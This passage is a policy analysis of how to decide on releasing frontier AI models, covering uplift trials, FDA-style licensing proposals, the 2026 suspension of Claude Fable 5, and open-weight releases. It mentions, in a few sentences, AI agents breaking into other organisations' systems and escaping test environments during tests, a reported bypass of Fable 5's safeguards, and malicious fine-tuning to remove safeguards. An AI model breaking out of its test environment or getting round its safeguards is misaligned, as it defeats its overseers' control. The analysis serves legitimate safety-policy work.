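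The surrogate problem reduces the trial's value further. Suppose a model that materially helps attackers has only an 85% chance of raising task success, because its help may lie in steps outside the trial. A trial with 95% power to detect higher task success then has only about an 81% chance of detecting material uplift. That is below the 83% it needs, so the trial is worth nothing under the usual 5% limit.

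The value of a trial depends as much on what the decision-maker already believes as on the trial itself. Anthropic added stronger protections as a precaution when it released Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. In August 2026 it went further, concluding in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor. If a developer already believes this, another trial with novices can change its decision about safeguards only if the result is convincing enough to justify relaxing them.

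### Unrepresentative participants, small samples and late results

Critics object that the volunteers in these trials are unlike real attackers. Active Site's participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. An attacker might work full-time for a year or have a team. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. On Anthropic's virology task, Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with people using it, averaging 4.0 critical failures over five attempts. A trial of unskilled users may therefore not show all that a model can do.

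METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a reply by a senior author of the Active Site trial. The author accepts that such trials may underestimate how much AI helps in the real world, because they measure participants' skill with AI as well as the model's abilities, but adds that nobody yet knows whether they under- or overestimate it. In some ways the work was easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and the AI group had models without safety filters. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which counts against the idea that more effort with AI would have changed the result.

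Another criticism, in *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, is that help to experts matters more and will come first. METR's author agrees that researchers should start piloting trials with experts, but expects these to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, nevertheless argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection against misuse by novices. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task people usually learn from a mentor, which gives this argument some support.

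Samples are small partly because trials need money and skilled staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR describes skilled staff as a greater constraint than cost, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing a second model with the same participants adds little to it. Anthropic's expert assessments are smaller still. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the company's conclusion that the model was unlikely to replace the rarest expertise. But it criticised the company for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and for not having a third party check the findings.

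Results also arrive late. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared almost eight months after it began. If the payoffs in the example build up evenly over a year and the developer waits eight months for the result, the trial with 95% power is worth 0.54 instead of 1.61.

Under the METR proposal, researchers would run a large trial about twice a year, rather than one for every release. Developers would continue to run quick automated tests on each model, and the trials would check what those tests mean in practice. Developers would also build their safeguards in advance, because these take months to develop and a trial might show an urgent need for them. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to be more dangerous than it thought, and would then tighten the safeguards. Under the proposal, this risk is acceptable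 only if the chance of misuse in the meantime is low and the company can still change or withdraw what it has released.

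## The 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5 and drug-style approval of AI models

A company that finds its AI model more dangerous than expected may be reluctant to withdraw it. Since 2023, several groups have proposed that governments license frontier models the way the FDA licenses drugs, with power to keep a model off the market or remove it. The US has no such law, but in June 2026 its government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch. Access returned 19 days later.

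### Proposals to license models like drugs

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with 20 experts to compare AI models with the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest. It describes the most capable models as at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It recommends an "approval gate" that would require developers to prove a model was safe before selling it. Outside auditors would check the evidence, and regulators would consider trials in real-world conditions. Developers would also have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that turned out to be harmful.

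The institute expected some problems. High compliance costs could favour large companies, and the regulator might depend on industry for expertise. The FDA also assesses most products for narrow uses, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test.

Because of the last problem, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) made a different recommendation. The US research group thought FDA methods would work best for particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job. It thought it might be impossible to identify all the possible harms of the underlying models in advance. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

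These proposals borrow mainly from drug licensing and seldom address two questions an appraisal body would ask: what people lose by going without a product, and what another study would be worth. The AI Now Institute came closest to appraisal when it described doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved. It also argued that AI policymakers had concentrated on harms and neglected evidence of benefits. Estimating the loss from keeping a model off the market requires that evidence.

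### What a drug-style regime needs

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before it can take a further step, such as releasing a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The tests and the regulator's power to refuse reinforce each other. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so to win approval, a firm tests more thoroughly and follows the regulator's methods.

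They compare drugs with frontier AI on the conditions that make this possible:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | Companies register each molecule with the regulator | Developers and users can modify a model, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
| Identifiable firms | Patents and high costs make developers easy to find | A few large companies lead, but cheaper training could bring in many more |
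| Measurable risks | Regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure them in large samples | Some harms have never occurred, and nobody can give them reliable probabilities |
| Observable testing and development | The regulator knows about each trial and sees its results | Developers disclose their tests inconsistently, although large training runs are visible to data-centre operators |
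| Enforceability | Insurers, prescribers and drug enforcement agencies limit unapproved sales | Developers may work in secret or in countries with weaker rules |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and measuring risk, and that measurement may be the greater of the two. They compare tests for dangerous AI behaviour with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test the scenarios they have already imagined. But a regulator that imposed the strictest possible limits whenever someone could imagine a catastrophe would never approve anything.

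AI also differs from drugs in when the danger starts. A drug that never reaches the market does little harm, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen or cause damage during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). Approval at release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins.

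These obstacles may not be permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. It required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. The United States may be starting in the same place with AI, since its first action against a frontier model was to force it off the market.

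### From Mythos Preview to the return of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations through a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing.

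The federal government had favoured rapid development with few restrictions, but in May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the White House compared the approval it had in mind for AI models with that of "an FDA drug".

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The order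 stated that nothing in the section on this review authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic launched two versions of a new model a week later, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

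At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Officials used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

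The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a recall because less capable models already on the market could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

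Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of US organisations that the government trusted. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) described intensive negotiations during those two weeks.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised to:

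- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- share information about misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop a common industry standard.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed similar conditions in the letter that lifted the controls, including a duty to report malicious activity to the government. He warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the technology site Noqta (2026).

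### The unpublished federal framework

On 3 August the White House declared the voluntary framework complete but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified, although the framework itself is not (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

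Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended a White House meeting the next day. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers would store a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

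Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This would make the tests more relevant to the final product, in line with Hill and colleagues' proposal to tie each verdict on AI in the NHS to a version. But testing a nearly final model leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the earlier action against Anthropic. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the criteria to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies had read rules that most open-source developers had not seen.

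Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House at the end of September. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls but is only "morally binding". The review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments.

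### The seven questions applied to the recall

The government may have had good reasons for withdrawing Fable 5, but it published too little for outsiders to check them. Claxton and colleagues' seven questions help identify what is missing.

The first question is whether the model's expected net effect was positive. To answer it, officials would have needed to estimate what users would lose without Fable 5 and how much harm the flaw in its safeguards could add. They published neither estimate. Anthropic said the recalled model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people" but did not estimate their loss. Some could have switched easily to another model, while others had probably built products on Fable 5.

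The harm depends on what attackers could do without Fable 5. In an appraisal, analysts compare a new drug with the best existing treatment, and the equivalent here is the best model that attackers could still use. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented little harm from that flaw. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had other information. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned anonymously sourced reports of concern that a group linked to China might exploit the flaw to reach Mythos-level abilities.

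Irrecoverable costs provide a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic could restore access within a day of the government's decision, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. The weeks without access were also a permanent loss, though probably a limited one for most users.

The next two questions concern research. The Amazon report created an obvious research question, which was how much the flaw would help a real attacker. The Commerce Department's letter did not give details of its concern, and Anthropic said on the first day that it had received only verbal evidence. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging such flaws, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

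- how far the flaw takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it requires;
- how easily other people could discover it.

A study based on these criteria could have informed the decision to restore the model or keep it offline. It could have been done while the public had no access, because only the testers needed to use the model. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they considered both the old and new versions of the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when they reached this view, so it is unclear how much of the 19 days was spent on testing rather than negotiation.

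Other evidence can be collected only when a model is in general use. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, and it can't observe how the public attacks a model unless the public can use it. Claxton and colleagues described the same difficulty for rare side effects.

The fifth question is whether time will resolve other uncertainties. Cyber risks are unusual in that delay can reduce the harm as well as the uncertainty, because defenders can use the time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. The executive order called for a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute the repairs. A delay is worth more if defenders use it well, and less if rival models with similar abilities are about to come out.

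### When to end a suspension

The last two questions are about whether the benefits of waiting exceed the losses. The answer changes as evidence arrives, so anyone who suspends a product needs a rule for when to lift the suspension. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a model is worth 10 units a day to its users. Somebody reports a flaw that will do 200 units of harm a day if it is serious and none if it is not. Testers need five days to determine whether it is serious, and the developer needs 19 days to repair it. The government can leave the model available during the test, suspend it at once but restore it if testers find the flaw is not serious, or suspend it for 19 days regardless of the result. Under all three policies, if the flaw is serious, the model is offline after the test until the repair is ready. The table gives the expected loss under each policy.

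| Chance that the flaw is serious | Suspend only if the test finds a serious flaw | Suspend at once, restore if the test clears the model | Suspend for 19 days regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 51 | 190 |
| 10% | 114 | 64 | 190 |
| 30% | 342 | 92 | 190 |

Suspending the model immediately and restoring it promptly if a test is reassuring is the best option when the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, officials would be right to suspend the model even though the flaw is probably harmless. But if they then ignored a reassuring test and kept the model offline for the full 19 days, the expected loss would be larger than if they had left it available during the test.

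The case for immediate suspension also depends on what other tools attackers have. If they could do most of the damage with rival models, a serious flaw might add only 20 units of harm a day instead of 200. Immediate suspension would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a serious flaw was above 50%. The dispute between Anthropic and the government over what other models could do was therefore central to the decision.

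The Atlantic Council published proposals that would supply some of the missing steps. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be, and explain how a company can appeal. Before an emergency suspension, it would have to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal.

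The written finding would probably have made the most difference, because Anthropic could have challenged it and outsiders could have assessed it. The expiry date would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, since the suspension lasted only 19 days. A better rule might tie the length of a suspension to the time a particular test takes. A requirement to show continuing harm could be too strict. In the example, it would stop officials from suspending a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, even though suspending it would be the better choice.

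### Trusted users and "only in research"

Restricting a model to trusted users looks like an "only in research" verdict. A small group gets access before the public does, and its experience may inform a later decision on general release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way, and the government did the same when it returned Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

OpenAI followed on 26 June with its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned a general release but, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. The administration cleared the models for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term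 default".

The study that accompanies an "only in research" verdict has a research question, a method and usually a comparison group, and its results go back to the body that made the decision. Trusted partners, by contrast, receive a model because they can use it for defence and are unlikely to misuse it, and neither the executive order nor the reported framework requires them to study anything.

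The choice of users also limits what anyone could learn. Patients in a good trial resemble the people who would later receive the treatment, but trusted partners are less likely than the public to misuse a model, which is the risk that worries the government. Their experience can show how capable the model is and how much it helps defenders, but even a year of responsible use by banks and software companies would provide little evidence of how often strangers, including criminals, would misuse it.

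Trusted access could become more like "only in research" without adding many users. The government and the developer could agree in advance on what to measure, such as how many serious software flaws the partners repair and how long independent testers need to defeat the safeguards. They could also agree on when the results are due and which results would lead to general release. The partners would provide the evidence on benefits, while the testers would stand in for people who can't safely be given access.

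Even without any research, trusted access can be worthwhile because it provides some of the model's benefits during the delay and gives defenders a head start. Its value then depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. If repairs stall after three weeks, a fourth week of restricted access keeps the model from the public for another week with little benefit.

### Whether this is licensing

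Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called the result a "de facto licensing system". In Conner's view, the administration now decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it first and when the public gets it, all without authorisation from Congress. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a supposedly voluntary request.

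Some on the right agree. An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a disguised preapproval regime for frontier models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao it was "soft compliance" because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

The administration's answer is in the executive order, which describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Its anonymous defence of the recall also presented export controls as an emergency measure. But the disclaimer applies to only one section of the order, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from elsewhere, so a company can decline the voluntary review and still lose access to its market. For about two and a half weeks, Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 to foreign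 nationals. Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The government has shown it can block a release, as the critics say, but the arrangement lacks much of what makes drug licensing useful. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the regulator requires particular tests and bases its decision on the results. Drug companies invest in large trials partly because they know what evidence the FDA expects. AI developers have no public standard, so the threat of a recall encourages them to stay on good terms with officials but gives them less guidance on what to test.

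Secrecy has some justification, because details of a cyber test could help attackers or help developers train models to pass it. The Atlantic Council accepts that technical details may need to stay classified but argues that the criteria for restricting a model should be public. It proposes that CAISI carry out the evaluations and that the export-control office act only on CAISI's written findings. CAISI would first need more money and a confirmed director. The Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended funding an AI regulator at least as well as those in other safety-critical industries, citing Britain's aviation authority, which has more than 1,000 staff.

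The lack of a fixed procedure also makes favouritism harder to rule out. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test its models. Conner does not claim the recall was retaliation, and accepts that another administration might have done the same. A published finding would have made it easier to tell whether the recall was retaliatory.

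Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Google would prefer voluntary safety audits checked by an independent body that has industry backing and federal supervision. OpenAI wants Congress to set a national standard. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would address parts of the problem.

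The European Union already has a legal procedure under which the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Developers do not need its approval before release, so this too is closer to a power of recall than to the FDA's veto. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped from test environments. That investigation may be the first test of the procedure. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, in which case it may not cover harm done before release.

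### What to do while evidence is missing

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can advance so quickly that policymakers have to decide what to do about a risk before there is much evidence about it. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave policymakers unprepared when the harm occurs.

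One response is to let products onto the market and correct problems as they appear. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that practitioners should develop standards from experience. This would be slower and messier than licensing, but more adaptable and less likely to protect large companies from new competitors. The argument is strongest where mistakes are small and visible, as with a fleet of 30 driverless cars, and weakest where a single failure could do great harm.

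Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to requiring strong evidence of harm before governments act. They argue that this standard leads policymakers to focus on easily measured risks and neglect others, and they note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help.

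In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on basing policy on scientific understanding, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. Requiring developers to disclose their tests or give outside researchers access costs far less than keeping a model off the market and makes later decisions better informed, but it does not settle whether the public should have the model in the meantime.

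Health technology assessment offers a way to approach that decision without defaulting to approval when harm is unproven or to rejection when safety is unproven. For an AI model, the seven questions could support release in one case and restriction in another, even if the evidence was equally thin in both. But somebody still has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the answer may depend almost entirely on that estimate.

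The default also determines who has to gather the evidence. If developers need approval, they have a strong reason to pay for studies. The AI Now Institute's report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If developers can release models freely, critics have to demonstrate the harm, often without full access to the models. Once a product is on sale, even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promised.

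A power of recall can weaken this incentive if companies can't predict how officials will use it. The Fable 5 suspension began with a report by researchers at another company, and the Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing problems with the government if disclosure can trigger enforcement. It recommends a review threshold that does not depend on what companies volunteer. Clear criteria would also let companies report minor flaws without risking a complete shutdown. The government would still need the ability to act on serious reports. It had that ability with Fable 5 only because Anthropic had kept control of the model's weights.

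## Releasing model weights that cannot be withdrawn

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, modify it and keep a copy. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in an evening because people used it through a service the company controlled. Neither a developer nor a government can shut off copies on other people's computers, so any harm those copies do is an irrecoverable cost of the release. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and their work helps explain when a developer should wait for more evidence and when waiting achieves little.

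### How OpenAI tested a model it could not recall

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests and set no new date. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, less than four weeks after Altman postponed it (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

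Developers usually test a model with its safeguards in place, but anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. To simulate such an attacker, OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for doing the tasks well. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a system.

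OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the tests addressed two questions. One was whether attackers could raise the larger model's capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity to "High", a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold.

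OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase those abilities, and said their results contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI ran these tests while it could still act on a bad result. But it could test only the retraining methods available in 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights. Hill and colleagues worried that AI products used in the NHS would change after researchers had tested them. An open model stays the same, but what people can do with it may change. A developer can allow for this by requiring a safety margin, and the comparison with o3 suggests gpt-oss had one.

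The comparison with other open models would be a weak safeguard by itself. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small advances could make open models much more dangerous without any single release looking significant. OpenAI's fixed threshold protects against this, provided the company does not change it.

### Why a study after release comes too late

The theory of irreversible choice began with decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed development that permanently destroys a natural environment. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

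Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a piece of land that the owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns the true benefits at the start of the second period. Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period and B₂ for the benefit in the second, with θ for the unknown facts and E for the average, as before. Then:

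value of waiting = B₁(preserve) + E[max of B₂(preserve, θ) and B₂(develop, θ)]

value of developing now = B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop, θ)]

An owner who waits can pick the better use of the land after learning the facts. An owner who develops now has only one option left, so the second formula contains no "max". The option value is what the owner gains by choosing after learning the facts instead of before:

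option value = E[max of B₂(preserve, θ) and B₂(develop, θ)] − max of E[B₂(preserve, θ)] and E[B₂(develop, θ)]

This has the same form as the value of perfect information. With only one option left, both terms equal E[B₂(develop, θ)], so their difference is zero. Research done after an irreversible decision therefore has no value for that decision, however accurate it is.

In the original ten-year example, approval with research yielded 5,200 QALYs because the health system could drop a harmful treatment after two years. If approval cannot be undone, it yields 2,000 with or without a study, while waiting for the study still yields 4,800.

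Research on a published model can still inform other decisions, such as whether to publish its successor or which software to repair first. This is often a good reason to do the research, but it does not help justify the original release.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes three conditions for gaining from delay: the benefits or costs are uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and someone can learn more in the meantime. A developer that postpones a release without running any tests may meet only the first two. The standard result that delay has value under these conditions applies to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a set of weights, but it can fail when people choose how much to invest and the benefits do not grow in proportion.

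### Irreversible decisions in health

Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, brought the idea into health appraisal. In their example, a health system can make an investment of 4,500 that it cannot recover, with a 40% chance of producing benefits of 400 a year forever and a 60% chance of 200 a year forever. At a 5% discount rate, investing now has an expected net value of 1,100, so a conventional appraisal would recommend it.

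If the health system waits a year, it will know which case is true and will invest only if the benefits are high. Waiting is worth 1,333, which is 233 more than investing now. There is a 60% chance that waiting avoids a bad investment, which saves 286 on average, but postponing the benefits loses about 52.

In Palmer and Smith's model, the health system learns the truth by waiting, but an appraisal body usually has to commission a study. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) showed that analysts can in that case measure the option value of delay as the value of sample information. If adoption is irreversible, the body should delay and run a trial whenever the trial's value exceeds its expected cost, including the health patients lose by going without the treatment.

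If the body can reverse its decision, adopting the treatment during the trial may be better. But reversal often costs something, which reduces the trial's value because unfavourable results are less likely to justify dropping the treatment, and the gain from dropping it is smaller.

The ten-year example shows how a decision gradually becomes irreversible as the loss from reversing it grows. Suppose dropping the treatment after a finding of harm loses C QALYs. Research finds harm 40% of the time, so approval with research yields 5,200 − 0.4C QALYs. If C is 1,000, it yields 4,800, the same as "only in research". If C is 8,000, the health system gains nothing by dropping the treatment, because continuing to use it for the remaining eight years would also lose 8,000. Approval with research then yields 2,000, the same as if the decision could not be reversed.

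### When a rival might release an equivalent model

Withholding a model does not prevent the harm if somebody else publishes an equivalent. Suppose the figures in the ten-year example measure the benefits and harms of an open-weight model in a common unit. Its developer can publish now or wait two years for the study. A rival may publish an equivalent model at the end of those two years, whatever the study finds.

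If the rival is certain to publish, waiting yields only 1,600, compared with 2,000 for publishing now. Whatever the study finds, the public gets the model for the remaining eight years, which yields an average of 200 a year.

| Chance that a rival publishes after two years | Publish now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 87.5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,600 |

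Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of a rival release is above 87.5%, so believing that a rival will probably publish is not a good enough reason for a developer to publish first.

Whether waiting is better also depends on how long the study and the rival take. The model has a 60% chance of being worth 1,000 a year, so waiting loses an average of 600 a year until the study is complete. It avoids an average loss of 400 a year until the rival publishes. Even if a rival is certain to publish, waiting is better if the rival takes more than one and a half times as long as the study. For a two-year study, that is more than three years.

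These thresholds depend on the invented odds. If the model's average effect is negative, publishing first never helps, since it only brings the expected harm forward. The calculation also assumes that the rival ignores the study. A public finding of serious harm might persuade the rival, or its government, to hold back, which would make the study more valuable.

A developer's belief that a rival will publish can also be partly self-fulfilling. If two developers each think the other is 90% likely to publish, both would publish immediately, although each would expect a better result if both waited for the study.

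Delaying gpt-oss could prevent little additional harm in biology, because rivals had mostly released comparable open models already. This argument would be much weaker for a model much more capable than every open one.

### From monitoring in 2024 to the Chinese models of 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, compared three government approaches to open model weights: restricting them, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) chose monitoring and recommended no restrictions on the models then available. It expected open weights to make AI tools more accessible to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

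NTIA's report called measuring the added risks and benefits "extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024), so the agency wanted to improve the evidence first. This resembles approval with research, except that the government cannot recall a model once its weights are published. Monitoring can reveal that a published model is dangerous and help the government prepare for the next one. The policy was more defensible for the models of 2024 than it would be for much more capable ones. NTIA acknowledged that it had little insight into future models.

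*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026. They included GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities.

If that lag indicates how soon an open rival would match a frontier model, waiting for the study in the example is justified only if it reports within about 2.7 to 4.7 months. OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss was well within that limit, but the Active Site trial's results appeared almost eight months after it began. Developers considering open release therefore need fast tests, and EPA reached a similar conclusion when it compared a five-day test for chemicals with a two-year one. The lag may be different in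 biology, and slower studies could still be worthwhile if the possible harm is much larger than in the example.

The US government had not restricted open weights in general by October 2026. The review framework the White House completed in August reportedly excludes them, so the models that are hardest to withdraw do not go through it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response to Chinese models, including limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors.

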